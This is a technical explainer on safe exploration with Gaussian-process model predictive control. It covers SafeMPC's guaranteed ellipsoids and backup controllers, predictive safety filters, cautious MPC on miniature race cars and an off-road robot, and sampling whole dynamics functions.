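SafeMPC's safety check includes the route to a measurement. Before each action, the controller looks for a short plan that starts with that action and ends in a known safe set, whatever the remaining model error. If it finds one, it applies the first input and plans again; otherwise, it continues with the last plan it found. *Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration* introduced the algorithm in 2018 and used it to explore the dynamics of a simulated pendulum. A year later, Koller and colleagues extended it to tasks where the controller must also reach a goal.

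### Coverage and a backup controller

As before, the controller starts from a prior model h and learns the model's error g with one Gaussian process (GP) for each component of the state. The theory allows noise in the measurements but not in the machine's response, and it assumes that the controller has access to the true state when it plans.

The guarantee depends on coverage and on a backup controller. Coverage means that g lies within βσ of the GP's mean μ for every component of the state and every version of the model that the controller ever learns, jointly with probability at least 1 − δ. The 2018 theory derives this from a norm bound B, so it holds at every state-input pair z, whichever points the planner chooses. The 2019 theory allows any statistical model and requires coverage only at T points per version of the model, where T is the number of steps in a plan. This can be enough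 because the prediction method evaluates the GP only once per step. However, the planner chooses these T points after it has seen the model, so a bound proved for T points fixed in advance could fail at exactly the points it picks.

The backup controller comes with a safe set. In the 2018 version, the state never leaves this set once the backup controller takes over. The 2019 version lets the state leave the set as long as it never violates the constraints. Berkenkamp points out that the Lyapunov method can supply both the controller and the set, with the certified policy as the backup controller and any region with flat faces inside the certified region of attraction as the safe set.

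Berkenkamp also shows how to allow for noise in the machine's response by adding a noise bound to every predicted set. This bound grows slowly but without limit during a run, so eventually no plan would fit inside the constraints. Koller and colleagues considered only a noise-free machine because it is hard to design a suitable backup controller and safe set for a noisy one.

### From one set of states to the next

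The controller knows the current state exactly, but from the next step on it knows only a region in which the state must lie. It describes this region as an ellipsoid with centre p and shape matrix Q:

E(p, Q) = {x : (x − p)ᵀ Q⁻¹ (x − p) ≤ 1}

Ellipsoids are convenient because a linear map turns one ellipsoid into another. The real dynamics are not linear, so the method uses a linear approximation and enlarges the resulting ellipsoid to account for the approximation error.

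Let z̄ = (p, u) be the centre of the current ellipsoid together with the planned input. The approximation uses the slope of h at z̄ and treats g as a constant, equal to the GP's mean μ(z̄). For any other point z, the error in component j is at most

βσⱼ(z̄) + ½ L∇h ‖z − z̄‖² + L_g ‖z − z̄‖

The term βσ covers the GP's error at the centre. The squared term covers the curvature of h, where L∇h limits how fast the slope of h can change. The last term covers the change in g between z̄ and z, where L_g is a Lipschitz constant for g. The norm bound implies that such a constant exists, but the controller must be given a large enough value for it.

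The method then replaces the distance ‖z − z̄‖ by its largest value in the ellipsoid, which is the length of the longest semi-axis. This gives one error bound per component, and together these bounds form a box. The method encloses the box in an ellipsoid, adds the ellipsoid that came out of the linear map, and encloses the sum in a final ellipsoid. (The papers print the shape matrix of the enclosed box as √p·diag(b), with p here the number of components and b the half-widths. The correct matrix is p·diag(b²).)

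Each enclosure adds states that the system cannot reach. An ellipsoid around a p-dimensional box extends √p times as far along each axis as the box does. The factor is 1.4 for a pendulum with two state components, 2 for a pole on a cart with four, and 3.5 for a quadrotor with twelve.

### How the sets grow, and how feedback slows the growth

The controller repeats this calculation for every step of the plan, using each ellipsoid as the input to the next. If coverage holds and the Lipschitz constants are large enough, the real state at each step lies in that step's ellipsoid.

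A system with one state component shows the growth, because there the ellipsoids are intervals and their half-widths simply add up. Let

x(t+1) = x(t) + u(t) + 0.1 x(t)² + g(x, u)

where βσ is 0.05 at every planned point and L_g is 0.2. The slope of h changes by 0.2 per unit of x, so L∇h is 0.2 as well. Suppose that the plan keeps the centre at 0, where the slope of h with respect to x is 1.

After one step, the half-width is 0.05, all of it from βσ. In the second step, the linear map carries over the 0.05, the GP's uncertainty adds another 0.05, the curvature adds ½ × 0.2 × 0.05² = 0.00025, and the change in g adds 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.01. The total is 0.110.

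Feedback slows the growth, as it does in tube MPC. The planned input becomes

u = K(x − p) + k

where the engineer fixes K in advance and the optimizer chooses k. With K = −0.5, the linear map halves the interval at each step. But the input now varies with the state, so the points z spread out in the input direction too, and the largest distance from the centre rises by a factor of √(1 + 0.5²) = 1.12. Feedback therefore shrinks the linear part while slightly enlarging the curvature and Lipschitz terms.

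| Steps ahead | No feedback, L_g = 0.2 | Feedback, L_g = 0.2 | Feedback, L_g = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.050 | 0.050 | 0.050 |
| 2 | 0.110 | 0.086 | 0.131 |
| 3 | 0.184 | 0.114 | 0.264 |
| 4 | 0.274 | 0.134 | 0.487 |
| 5 | 0.386 | 0.149 | 0.867 |

With feedback, the half-width never exceeds 0.20 for any plan length when L_g = 0.2, but it grows by more than 60% per step when L_g = 1. A norm bound of 1 implies L_g = 1 for a squared-exponential kernel with a length scale of 1, so this value is not extreme. The method assumes that g pushes the state outwards as much as L_g allows at every step, which few real systems do.

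Koller and colleagues offer an alternative that also linearizes the GP's mean. It needs Lipschitz constants only for σ and the slopes of h and μ. These are known functions, so a computer can estimate the constants without any assumption about L_g. The resulting sets can be larger, however. For a GP with a single measurement, s = ℓ = 1 and λ = 0.01, σ rises by up to 0.88 per unit of distance. With β = 2, the term that replaces L_g‖z − z̄‖ is then 1.8 times the distance, compared with 1.0 times for L_g = 1. The alternative does better where plenty of data have made σ small and flat.

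### The planning problem and its fallback

Let R₀ be the current state and R₁ to R_T the predicted ellipsoids. At each step, SafeMPC chooses the inputs k that minimize a cost, subject to these conditions:

- Each ellipsoid follows from the previous one by the prediction method above.
- R₁ to R_(T−1) lie inside the state constraints.
- All inputs that the feedback rule could apply in R₀ to R_(T−1) lie inside the input constraints.
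- R_T lies inside the safe set.

Checking that an ellipsoid lies inside the constraints is easy if the constraints have flat faces. For a limit of the form aᵀx ≤ b, the condition is

aᵀp + √(aᵀQa) ≤ b

The square root is the constraint tightening. The two-model controller of Aswani and colleagues took this margin from a fixed bound W. In SafeMPC it depends on σ along the plan, so the optimizer can reduce the margin by choosing a route through states where the GP's uncertainty is low. The margins also shrink as the controller collects data.

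The condition on R_T limits how long a plan can be. If the safe set in the example runs from −0.15 to 0.15 and L_g is 0.2, a plan centred on 0 can have five steps with feedback but only two without it. A longer plan can return from states further away, but its ellipsoids grow, and the last one may be too large to fit in the safe set.

When the optimizer finds no plan that meets the conditions, the controller follows the remaining inputs of its previous plan and then switches to the backup controller, unless the optimizer finds a new plan in the meantime. With T = 4, for instance, three planned inputs remain after the controller has used the first. The controller starts inside the safe set, so it has a valid fallback even before its first plan.

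### Why the controller stays safe

The safety proof takes four steps:

1. The optimizer returns a plan. The controller knows the current state, so that state lies in R₀.
2. If the real state lies in one ellipsoid of the plan, coverage at the centre and the Lipschitz constants put the next real state in the next ellipsoid.
3. Repeating this argument along the plan keeps the real state inside all the ellipsoids. They lie inside the constraints, and the last one lies inside the safe set.
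4. At the next time step, the controller either has a new plan, to which the same argument applies, or continues with the old one. The old ellipsoids still contain the real state, and when the old plan ends, the state is in the safe set and the backup controller takes over.

Only the second step relies on coverage. The others use set arithmetic and the assumption about the backup controller. Coverage holds for all versions of the model together with probability 1 − δ, so the guarantee holds jointly over the whole run. The optimizer doesn't have to find the best plan, or any plan, but any plan it reports as meeting the conditions must actually meet them.

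The proof does not establish recursive feasibility. In ordinary robust MPC, the old plan with one step of the backup controller appended is always a valid new plan, but in SafeMPC it can fail the new check.

One reason is that new data can shift the error bounds instead of only narrowing them. Suppose the GP places g between 0 and 0.10 at a planned point, then between 0.06 and 0.14 after an update, and the true value is 0.08. Both intervals contain the true value, but a plan that was acceptable only because g could not exceed 0.10 is no longer acceptable. Berkenkamp gives this as the reason a model update can make the problem infeasible.

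The other reason is the last step of the candidate. The backup controller keeps the real system safe, but the enlarged ellipsoid that the method would predict under it may extend outside the safe set. In the 2019 version, even the real state may temporarily leave the safe set.

The fallback avoids both problems because it never rechecks the old plan. The old check used bounds that hold with the same joint probability, so its conclusion about the real machine is still valid. A safe sequence of inputs therefore still exists at the next step, even when the optimization problem has no solution. However, the controller may return to the safe set unnecessarily and make no progress on its task.

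### A separate plan for performance

The safety plan is a poor guide to good performance because its ellipsoids describe the worst case instead of the likely outcome, and because it has to be short. Koller and colleagues give the example of a race car. Emergency braking takes little time, but to judge a steering movement before a bend, the driver has to consider how fast the car will be going after it.

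SafeMPC therefore optimizes two plans together. The performance plan covers the next H steps and minimizes the expected cost, using approximate predictions without guarantees. The safety plan covers the next T steps and must meet all the conditions above. The two plans must share their first input, which is the only one the controller applies before it plans again. Every input the machine receives is therefore part of a plan that meets the safety conditions, and errors in the performance plan don't endanger the machine.

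A simpler design would let the performance planner choose an input on its own and then apply the nearest safe one. The 2019 paper gives an example of how this can fail. The state is an integer, the input is −1, 0 or 1, and the next state is x + u, with no model error. The cost is −2 at state −1, −1 at state 1, and 0 everywhere else, and all states from 0 upwards are safe. The system starts at 0.

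The performance planner plans a move to −1, which has the lowest cost but is unsafe. The nearest safe input to −1 is 0, so the system stays at 0, with a cost of 0, at this and every later step. A planner that accounts for cost and safety together picks the input 1 and reaches the best safe state immediately.

### The predictive safety filter

Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, extended their safety check for linear systems to nonlinear ones and called the result a predictive safety filter. A reinforcement learning algorithm, which learns by trial and error from a reward or cost, proposes each input, and the filter changes it only as much as needed to keep a backup plan that leads to a safe set.

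The fallback resembles SafeMPC's. When the filter finds no full-length plan, it looks for one a step shorter, which should exist because the rest of the previous plan is a candidate. If it keeps failing, it shortens the plan further until the state is in the safe set, where a known controller takes over.

The filter plans with a single best model and tightens the constraints by a fraction that grows along the plan. Wabersich and Zeilinger chose this over computing a set of possible states for each step because, they argue, Lipschitz-based estimates can become prohibitively large. The tightening works if some feedback rule would bring the real state back towards the planned one at a known rate, even if the rule itself is unknown. The filter also keeps its plans in regions where the model's error set is small enough.

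This method needs joint coverage as much as SafeMPC does. If coverage holds, the main theorem guarantees that, for every amount of tightening, some error size is small enough for the filter to keep the system safe, provided that it finds a plan at the start. The theorem does not give that size. Wabersich and Zeilinger suggest reducing the permitted error until simulations with randomly drawn models satisfy the tightened constraints, but passing these simulations does not prove that the error is small enough.

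They used the filter on a simulated pendulum that had to swing from hanging down, at 0°, to upright, at 180°, without passing 185°. The safe set was a region around the hanging position. In 8 episodes of 70 steps, a simple learning algorithm swung the pendulum up without violating the limits, and the filter intervened less as the model improved. Without the filter, the same algorithm violated them. They tightened each limit by 2% one step ahead and, by the paper's formula, by 38% at the end of a 20-step plan. The error set extended only one standard deviation from the prediction. A Gaussian variable lies within one standard deviation of its mean only 68% of the time, so the experiment did not meet the theorem's condition.

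The integer example only partly applies to this filter. A planner that ignores the filter will keep proposing −1, but Wabersich and Zeilinger intend the learning algorithm to treat the machine and the filter together as its environment. An algorithm that learns from the results would learn that proposing −1 gives a cost of 0 and proposing 1 gives a cost of −1. It could still waste many trials on proposals that the filter changes, which joint planning avoids.

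Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021), in *Predictive control barrier functions*, point out that the filter's guarantee depends on its model assumptions and can fail under small deviations from them. They add a second planning problem that always has a solution because it penalizes constraint violations instead of forbidding them, and they prove that it steers the system back to states where the original filter works. This limits the damage from a wrong bound but does not prevent the violation. *Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filters for Probabilistic Neural Network Dynamics* (2026) applies the filter to neural-network models.

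### Exploring with a pendulum

Both SafeMPC papers used the simulated pendulum from the Lyapunov experiments, again with an inaccurate linear prior model. The GP started with 25 measurements from inside the safe set. The experiments set no limits on the state, so only the requirement to end in the safe set kept the pendulum from falling.

In one experiment, the researchers could reset the pendulum to any state. At each of 300 iterations, the algorithm picked the state and input with the greatest uncertainty among those from which it could plan a return to safety. The researchers tried plans of one to five steps and measured how much information the samples gave about g.

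Plans of four steps worked best. With one step, the algorithm could sample only states from which the pendulum could return immediately, and the amount of information it collected soon levelled off. With five steps, the last ellipsoid was at first too large to fit into the safe set from most states, so exploration began slowly. Shorter plans collected more information early on and longer plans collected more once the GP had become more accurate, so Koller and colleagues suggest lengthening the plan during the run.

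A second experiment removed the resets, so the controller had to travel to each state it measured during a run of 200 steps. A safety plan of four steps was again best, with five slightly behind. Adding a separate five-step performance plan, which aimed for uncertain states, increased the information gained for every safety plan length except one step. The performance plan could target distant uncertain states while the safety plan provided the return.

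These results on efficiency show that the return requirement still allows exploration and that an intermediate length works best, but they do not measure how often the guarantee fails.

### Moving a cart with an upright pole

The other test in the 2019 paper compares safety directly. A simulated cart had to move from position −2 to 2.6 while balancing a pole. The rail ended at 3.0, just beyond the goal, and the pole was not allowed to hit the floor. The controller started with no data, ran 8 episodes of 50 steps each, and updated its GP after every episode. The researchers repeated the whole experiment six times.

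The baseline, cautious MPC, used the same performance plan with approximate limits on the probability of a violation, but had no safety plan or fallback. SafeMPC used a two-step safety plan. The cost is the summed squared distance to the goal in the last episode, averaged over the rollouts that did not fail.

| Steps in the performance plan | Cautious MPC: failed rollouts | Cautious MPC: cost | SafeMPC: failed rollouts | SafeMPC: cost |
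|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 87.5% | 282 | 0% | over 1,000 |
| 10 | 10.4% | 164 | 0% | 661 |
| 15 | 18.7% | 153 | 0% | 163 |

At 15 steps, SafeMPC removed the failures, and its cost was only 7% higher. At 10 steps its cost was four times that of cautious MPC, and at 5 steps it seems to have achieved almost nothing. A cart that never leaves its starting position has a summed squared distance of about 1,080. The paper's formula multiplies the distance by 0.1, but the table apparently leaves this factor out, since even a cart that never moved would otherwise have a cost of only 108. Without a long enough performance plan, SafeMPC may therefore have kept the cart safe mostly by barely moving it.

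Each setting had 48 rollouts, from eight episodes in each of six repetitions, so cautious MPC failed 42, 5 and 9 times. SafeMPC never failed, which is good evidence that it improves on 42 or 9 failures and weaker evidence that it improves on 5. However, 48 rollouts are too few to measure very small failure rates. If the rollouts were independent, a controller with a true failure rate of 6% would still complete all 48 without failing about one time in twenty. The rollouts were not fully independent, because the episodes in each repetition shared a model that the controller kept improving.

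Koller and colleagues attribute the baseline's crashes to two causes. With a short performance plan, cautious MPC did not account for the later consequences of an action. With a long one, the optimizer sometimes found no plan that met the constraints, and the controller had no backup. The second explanation suggests that some of SafeMPC's advantage came simply from having a backup controller. The comparison did not include a cautious MPC with the same backup, which would have shown how much the ellipsoids contributed.

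Without the performance plan, SafeMPC found no reasonable strategy for the cart. Performance improved steadily from episode to episode with safety plans of one or two steps, but fluctuated with three or four. Koller and colleagues suspect that longer safety plans permitted more aggressive movements, after which the controller had to switch to its fallback more often.

### Where the simulations depart from the theorem

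The theorem does not cover these simulations, because several of its conditions did not hold:

- The researchers fixed β at 2, the same shortcut that led to violations in the later tests of SafeOpt.
- The GP held at most 150 measurements. When more were available, the algorithm kept the most informative ones. Leaving out data raises σ, which is cautious, but the standard proof follows the measurements in the order in which they arrive and does not directly allow the controller to discard some of them later.
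- The backup controller in the 2019 experiments came from the true equations of the system, linearized around the upright position. In 2018, the researchers designed it from the inaccurate prior model, but on the pendulum they took the safe set from the true region of attraction in both papers. Nobody has these equations for a real machine.
- To find the longest axis of each ellipsoid, the algorithm ran an iterative method for a fixed number of rounds. If such a method stops early, its answer tends to be too small, and so does the next ellipsoid. Koller and colleagues found the accuracy sufficient in practice.

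The backup controller is the most serious of these departures for anyone using SafeMPC on hardware. An engineer can raise β and accept slower exploration, but without a working backup controller, no plan is guaranteed to be safe. The Lyapunov method could provide a certified region for the backup controller, though it needs its own initial policy and a grid over the states.

### The price of guaranteed ellipsoids

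Scampicchio and colleagues call the prediction method rigorous and practical to compute, but overly conservative and dependent on constants that are hard to evaluate. The example with L_g = 1 supports both criticisms. If the engineer sets L_g too low, the ellipsoids may miss the real state even though βσ covers g at every centre, and if L_g is too high, the ellipsoids soon outgrow the safe set. *Sampling-based Reachability Analysis* (2020), which implements the method for comparison, also makes the method's validity depend on known upper bounds for the Lipschitz constants.

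Later methods reduce this growth in different ways. *Finite-Sample-Based Reachability for Safe Control with Gaussian Process Dynamics* (2025) observes that errors carried from step to step grow exponentially when the Lipschitz constant of the dynamics exceeds 1, and it avoids most of this growth by sampling whole dynamics functions. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) keeps SafeMPC's check that a backup controller can recover the system, but replaces the guaranteed ellipsoids with Gaussian approximations of the predicted states. The resulting ellipsoids don't require a worst-case allowance at every step, but they may fail to contain the real state even if the GP's error bounds cover g everywhere.

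## Race cars and off-road robots with approximate error bounds

SafeMPC's predicted sets grow so fast that its safety plans have to stay short. A race car needs a new input every few hundredths of a second and has to drive close to the edge of the track. In *Cautious Model Predictive Control using Gaussian Process Regression*, Hewing, Kabzan and Zeilinger (2017) considered guaranteed sets like SafeMPC's very conservative and demanding to compute. They used approximations that were easier to compute, "at the cost of strict guarantees", to race miniature cars. Ostafew, Schoellig and Barfoot had made a similar choice in 2016 with a 900 kg off-road robot.

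### From model uncertainty to a safety margin

Like SafeMPC, both controllers start with a prior model h and a Gaussian process (GP) for its error g. Engineers can make g easier to learn by leaving out the parts of the motion that geometry already determines. A car's position and heading follow from its velocities, so Hewing and colleagues learned errors only in the forward, sideways and turning velocities. These errors depended on the same three velocities, the motor command and the steering angle.

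The planner describes each future state by a mean m and a covariance matrix S, instead of a set that must contain the state. One step of the prediction is

m(i+1) = h(m(i), u(i)) + μ(m(i), u(i))

S(i+1) = A S(i) Aᵀ + Σ + W

where A is the slope of h + μ at the mean, Σ is the GP's variance there, and W is the variance of random disturbances such as bumps. S starts at zero because the controller measures the current state. This method is called linearization, because it treats the dynamics as a straight line around the mean. As in tube MPC, a fixed feedback rule can slow the growth of S.

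The safety requirement is a chance constraint: at each predicted step, the state must respect the limit with at least probability p. For a limit aᵀx ≤ b and a Gaussian state, this becomes

aᵀm + κ√(aᵀSa) ≤ b

with κ = 2 for p = 97.7% and κ = 3 for p = 99.9%. SafeMPC tightens its constraints with a formula of the same form. But its matrix describes a region that the state cannot leave if the error bounds hold, whereas S describes the spread of an approximate distribution.

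If there are several limits, the planner can divide the permitted probability of failure among them. For example, 5% over two limits gives 2.5% each and κ = 1.96. (The printed formula divides the required 95% instead, which would make the margin slightly negative. The experiments did not use it.)

Two other methods handle nonlinear dynamics better than linearization. For some kernels, including the squared exponential, moment matching calculates the exact mean and variance of the next state from a Gaussian current state, then treats the next state as Gaussian too. The sigma-point transform, which Ostafew and colleagues used, runs a few chosen states through the model and takes the mean and variance of the results.

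### Where coverage is lost

None of these methods gives the true distribution of the state. Suppose x is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, and the next state is x². Linearization predicts 0 with no uncertainty, because the slope of x² at 0 is zero. Moment matching gives the correct mean of 1 and standard deviation of 1.41, but the true distribution is lopsided. The next state exceeds the mean by more than three standard deviations with a probability of 2.2%, compared with 0.13% for a Gaussian. Few machines have dynamics this nonlinear over the spread of states in one prediction, and in a one-step test by Hewing and colleagues, linearization and moment matching gave similar results.

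A larger error comes from adding the GP's variance at every step as if the model's mistakes were independent. Because g is a fixed function, a model that underestimates the friction now will probably underestimate it at the next step too.

The example from SafeMPC shows the effect. The system is x(t+1) = x(t) + u(t) + 0.1x(t)² + g, the error bound βσ is 0.05 everywhere, and the plan keeps the mean at 0 without feedback. Here β is 2, so the GP's standard deviation is 0.025. The last column shows the result when g is 0.05 throughout, which the error bound allows.

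| Steps ahead | SafeMPC's guaranteed half-width | Two standard deviations in cautious MPC | Real state if g = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.050 | 0.050 | 0.050 |
| 2 | 0.110 | 0.071 | 0.100 |
| 3 | 0.184 | 0.087 | 0.151 |
| 4 | 0.274 | 0.100 | 0.204 |
| 5 | 0.386 | 0.112 | 0.258 |

The GP's bounds cover g at every point, but the state leaves the predicted range at the second step. By the fifth step, its deviation is more than twice what the margin allows.

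The Zurich group later examined this problem in *On Simulation and Trajectory Prediction with Gaussian Process Dynamics* (Hewing, Arcari and colleagues, 2019), using the system x(t+1) = 0.95x(t) + θ + w(t), where θ is an unknown constant and w is noise. After 30 steps, uncertainty about θ contributes a standard deviation to the state that is 15.7 times θ's own. A planner that treats θ as a new random number at every step calculates a factor of only 3.1. Without the noise, a margin of three of the planner's standard deviations would contain the state with a probability of 45% instead of 99.7%.

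Feedback reduces the gap between the predicted and actual states. If it halves the gap at each step, a constant error builds up to 2 times its size, while independent errors typically build up to about 1.15 times the size of a single error. The miniature cars' planner, however, assumed no feedback in its predictions.

Hewing and colleagues proposed including the covariances between steps in the linearized calculation, which makes computing time grow with the square of the plan's length instead of linearly. The method worked almost perfectly for an unknown constant like θ but gave significant errors when the unknown quantity multiplied the state. In *The Past Does Matter*, Ridderbusch, Ober-Blöbaum and Goulart (2022) also found that earlier work had wrongly assumed independence, and they developed a correction for continuous-time models.

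The risk also accumulates over a run, because chance constraints apply to each step separately. In a simulation of an underwater vehicle, Hewing, Kabzan and Zeilinger allowed a 2.28% chance of violating each limit at each step. If errors were independent and the vehicle stayed at the tightened limit for ten seconds (100 steps), the chance of at least one violation could reach 90%.

On the miniature cars, the controller used a margin of one standard deviation in the most uncertain direction. With this margin, the formula guarantees only a 1 − e^(−1/2), or 39%, probability of staying on the track at each step. This is pessimistic because the formula counts errors in all directions, while a car near one edge of the track leaves it only by drifting towards that edge. If the error is Gaussian, the chance of drifting that far is 16%. To guarantee 99%, the formula would require a margin three times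 as wide. To be less conservative, the controller also tightened the constraints for only the first 20 of the 30 planned steps.

Finally, a GP with hundreds of measurements is too slow for a race car, so the cars' controller summarized its data through ten inducing points, which are reference inputs placed along its previous plan. The summary is accurate near that plan and gets worse further away. The proved formulas for β apply to the exact μ and σ, so they do not cover the summary. According to Scampicchio and colleagues, this type of approximation is the most popular of its family in practice, but its performance is difficult to assess rigorously. Some simpler approximations can make the GP overconfident.

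To save more time, the controller calculated S along the previous plan and kept the margins fixed while it optimized the new one, so it could not favor routes with less uncertainty, as SafeMPC can. Its plans also did not have to end in a safe set. Koller and colleagues later attributed some of cautious MPC's crashes in their cart simulation to the lack of a backup.

### Five kilometres off road

An operator drove the Toronto robot along a path by hand. The robot then repeated the path on its own, locating itself with a stereo camera and planning ten times a second. Limits on its sideways and heading errors kept it away from trees and walls, and the planner tightened these limits by three predicted standard deviations.

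Ostafew and colleagues compared three versions of the controller, all of which learned from experience. One had no limits on the state, one had limits but no margin for uncertainty, and one had both. The last two differ only in the margin, so comparing them isolates its effect.

A 50 kg robot drove the same path three times with each version on a smooth concrete floor. On the first run, both versions without a margin went too far sideways in the turns. The version with the margin slowed to about 0.5 m/s, half the robot's top speed, and stayed within its limits. It drove faster on later runs as the GP's uncertainty fell.

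The second test used the 900 kg robot on loose ground, where its wheels dug ruts that changed the dynamics from run to run. Only the version with the margin stayed within the limits on all ten runs. With that version, the robot then drove a 900-metre route around the university's aerospace institute five times, over grass, dirt, pavement and slopes. It stayed within the limits every time, and its travel time fell by almost half. By the fifth run it had collected over 25,000 measurements but used at most 180 at a time.

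Across the three tests, the version with the margin completed 18 runs without a violation. If the runs were independent, a controller that broke its limits on 15% of them would have about a 5% chance of doing the same. The true violation rate may be much lower, since the robot's errors usually stayed well inside the limits. But the robot measured those errors with the same camera system it used for steering, so a localization error could have hidden a violation.

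### From simulated races to full-size cars

*Cautious NMPC with Gaussian Process Dynamics for Autonomous Miniature Race Cars* (Hewing, Liniger and Zeilinger, 2017) first reports simulations of cautious MPC. The researchers changed every parameter of the simulated car by up to 15%, so that the prior model was wrong, and collected 350 data points from one lap with an ordinary MPC controller. They then simulated 200 laps with random disturbances for each controller. The controller had to finish each calculation within 30 milliseconds.

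| Controller | Lap time | Track violations (mean squared, × 10⁻³) | Average computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior model only | 9.55 s | 65.1 | 10 ms |
| Cautious MPC, full GP | 8.80 s | 0.68 | 102 ms |
| Cautious MPC, ten inducing points | 8.90 s | 1.20 | 12 ms |
| True model | 8.76 s | 2.88 | 10 ms |

The first row leaves out eight laps on which the car lost the track completely, so it makes the prior model look better than it was. Cautious MPC with ten inducing points was nearly as fast as with the full GP and easily met the time limit, although updating the inducing points took another 2.5 ms. It still violated the track limits slightly. Hewing and colleagues had made these limits soft, letting the planner exceed them with a penalty, so that it would always find a plan.

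On the real miniature cars, the controller had only 20 milliseconds per step. The researchers drove 20 laps with the prior model, trained the GP on 325 data points from those laps, and drove 20 more with cautious MPC.

| Measure | Prior model only | Cautious MPC |
|---|---|---|
| Average lap time | 10.32 s | 9.61 s |
| Fastest lap | 9.65 s | 9.27 s |
| Average one-step prediction error | 0.73 | 0.33 |
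| Average computing time | 18.2 ms | 17.2 ms |
| Calculations finished within 20 ms | 76.3% | 99.8% |

The average lap was almost 7% faster with cautious MPC, even though the car reached higher top speeds with the prior model. With the prior model, it often arrived too fast at slow corners and had several small collisions with the track's edge. Hewing and colleagues describe the driving with cautious MPC as much more consistent and safe, but they did not publish collision counts for either controller. They also didn't test the learned model without the margin, so it is unclear from the experiment how much of the improvement came from caution and how much from better predictions.

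In 2019, Kabzan, Hewing, Liniger and Zeilinger applied the method to a full-size race car built by the student team AMZ Driverless in Zurich. The controller kept learning as the car drove. It stored 300 data points, chosen for the information they added, and reduced lap times by 10%.

Other groups have since put learned models on large vehicles. *Learning Model Predictive Control with Error Dynamics Regression for Autonomous Racing* (2023) describes a controller that also learns the error of a prior model. It was less sensitive to tuning than an earlier method that learned the whole model, and predicted better when data were scarce. The researchers tested it on a one-tenth-scale car and on a full-size car from the Indy Autonomous Challenge, a competition for driverless race cars. *A Learning Based Nonlinear Model Predictive Controller for a Real Go Kart* uses GPs to learn a go-kart's dynamics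 without a physical model.

### What a good record can prove

The case for approximate bounds is that they work on machines with little time to compute. The go-kart paper calls GP regression remarkably effective and says that methods for reducing its computation make it suitable for strict real-time use. The off-road comparison gives direct evidence about safety, because the margin prevented violations that occurred when the same learning method was used without it. A controller with a rigorous bound could not have produced that evidence if it were too slow or too conservative to drive the car.

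The theoretical objection is that a controller can succeed in the states where it was tested and still fail often in others. McKinnon and Schoellig, the latter a member of the off-road team, wrote that the validity of safety guarantees depends critically on an accurate bound on the model error. Twenty laps of the miniature track involve nearly 10,000 control decisions, but most are for the same few corners, so they provide little evidence about how the car would handle a wet patch or a worn tyre.

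Ostafew and colleagues themselves gave the example of a robot that learns a path in summer and will probably be overconfident when it first drives that path in snow. The GP has plenty of data for the path, so its σ is small even though g has changed. A larger κ would help little if σ is close to zero.

Theoretical guarantees for learning-based controllers still rest on assumptions that are hard to verify on race cars and off-road robots. Maiworm, Limon and Findeisen (2019), in *Online learning-based Model Predictive Control with Gaussian Process Models and Stability Guarantees*, prove that a controller satisfies its constraints at every step while its GP learns. But the proof requires a fixed limit on the prediction error, and they tested the controller only in simulation. Hewing's (2020) thesis, *Predictive Control of Uncertain Systems*, gives safety guarantees in its half on linear systems,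 but the half on learned models, which includes the racing experiments, relies on approximate uncertainty estimates.

The weight given to a good record should depend on the damage a violation would cause. Relying on an approximate margin is reasonable if a miniature car is allowed to scrape a barrier, or if the robot's limits lie well inside the space between the trees. For a full-size car beside a concrete wall, the experiments do not establish a failure rate low enough to do without another safeguard. A predictive safety filter could serve as that safeguard, and *A predictive safety filter for learning-based racing control* (Tearle, Wabersich and colleagues, 2021) adapts one to racing, but the filter also needs a valid error bound.

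### Practice in 2025

By 2025, GP-based MPC was an established technique. In their review that year, Scampicchio and colleagues described a "plethora of successful implementations" across many applications and said the method was evidently effective in practice. They still found many open questions in the theory, including how to account for the approximations that make planning fast enough and how to update the model during operation. They consider error bounds with a hand-chosen β very useful in practice if engineers choose β carefully, although such bounds carry no joint guarantee.

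Racing researchers also worked on measuring the state, which cautious MPC treats as exact. Hewing and colleagues had left out the learned correction for the miniature cars' sideways velocity, partly because they could not estimate that velocity reliably. *Learning-based model predictive control with moving horizon state estimation for autonomous racing* (2025) combines a learning controller with an estimator that reconstructs the state from a window of recent measurements. The paper notes that racing research favours MPC over other model-based methods, especially for steering, and that a car at its handling limits needs an accurate model.

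## Sampling whole dynamics functions to reduce excess caution

SafeMPC's ellipsoids soon grow too large to plan with, while cautious MPC's margins can fail to cover the true state. Both methods predict one step at a time and carry forward only a region or a distribution for the state. This leaves out which dynamics function produced each predicted state, although the real system follows a single function throughout.

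### A fixed error treated as a changing one

In the system x(t+1) = x(t) + θu(t), θ is a fixed but unknown number between −1 and 1. The state starts at 0, and the controller applies the input +1 and then −1. The first input moves the state by θ and the second moves it back by θ, so the state returns to 0 whatever θ is.

A step-by-step calculation gives a range of −1 to 1 for the state after the first input. Applying the second input to every state in that range, again with every θ, gives −2 to 2. The state could reach 2 only if θ were 1 at the first step and −1 at the second.

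The table adds the calculation that cautious MPC would make if θ had a standard deviation of 0.5.

| Inputs | True range after two steps | Step-by-step sets | Two standard deviations, errors treated as independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1, then +1 | ±2 | ±2 | ±1.4 |
| +1, then −1 | 0 | ±2 | ±1.4 |

The step-by-step sets are exact when the error keeps pushing in the same direction and far too large when it cancels. Calculating the sets as if errors were independent gives the wrong size in both cases, and in the first case the sets are too small to be safe. *Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration*, the SafeMPC paper, stresses that its method does not assume independent errors. The method's sets are therefore safe, but they also allow for dynamics functions that change at every step.

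Prediction errors often cancel in practice. If a car responds more strongly to steering than its model predicts, it turns too far at the start of a lane change and then too far back at the end. Prajapat, Lahr and colleagues (2024) criticized SafeMPC in *Towards safe and tractable Gaussian process-based MPC* for ignoring this cancellation, and also for its use of ellipsoids and global Lipschitz constants. One alternative is to learn a model that predicts several steps ahead directly, but they point out that such a model has more inputs and is harder to learn.

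They proposed sampling instead. In the example, the planner would pick a value of θ, simulate the whole plan with it, and repeat this for many other values. Every simulated path would end at 0.

### Drawing a function from a Gaussian process

If a Gaussian process (GP) models an unknown function g, the planner has to draw whole functions. It can't store a function's values at infinitely many points, but a simulation needs only the values along its path. The planner draws a value for g at the current state and input, computes the next state, and adds the drawn value to the GP's data as if it were an exact measurement. It then draws the value at the next point from the updated GP, so g keeps the same value if the path returns to an earlier point.

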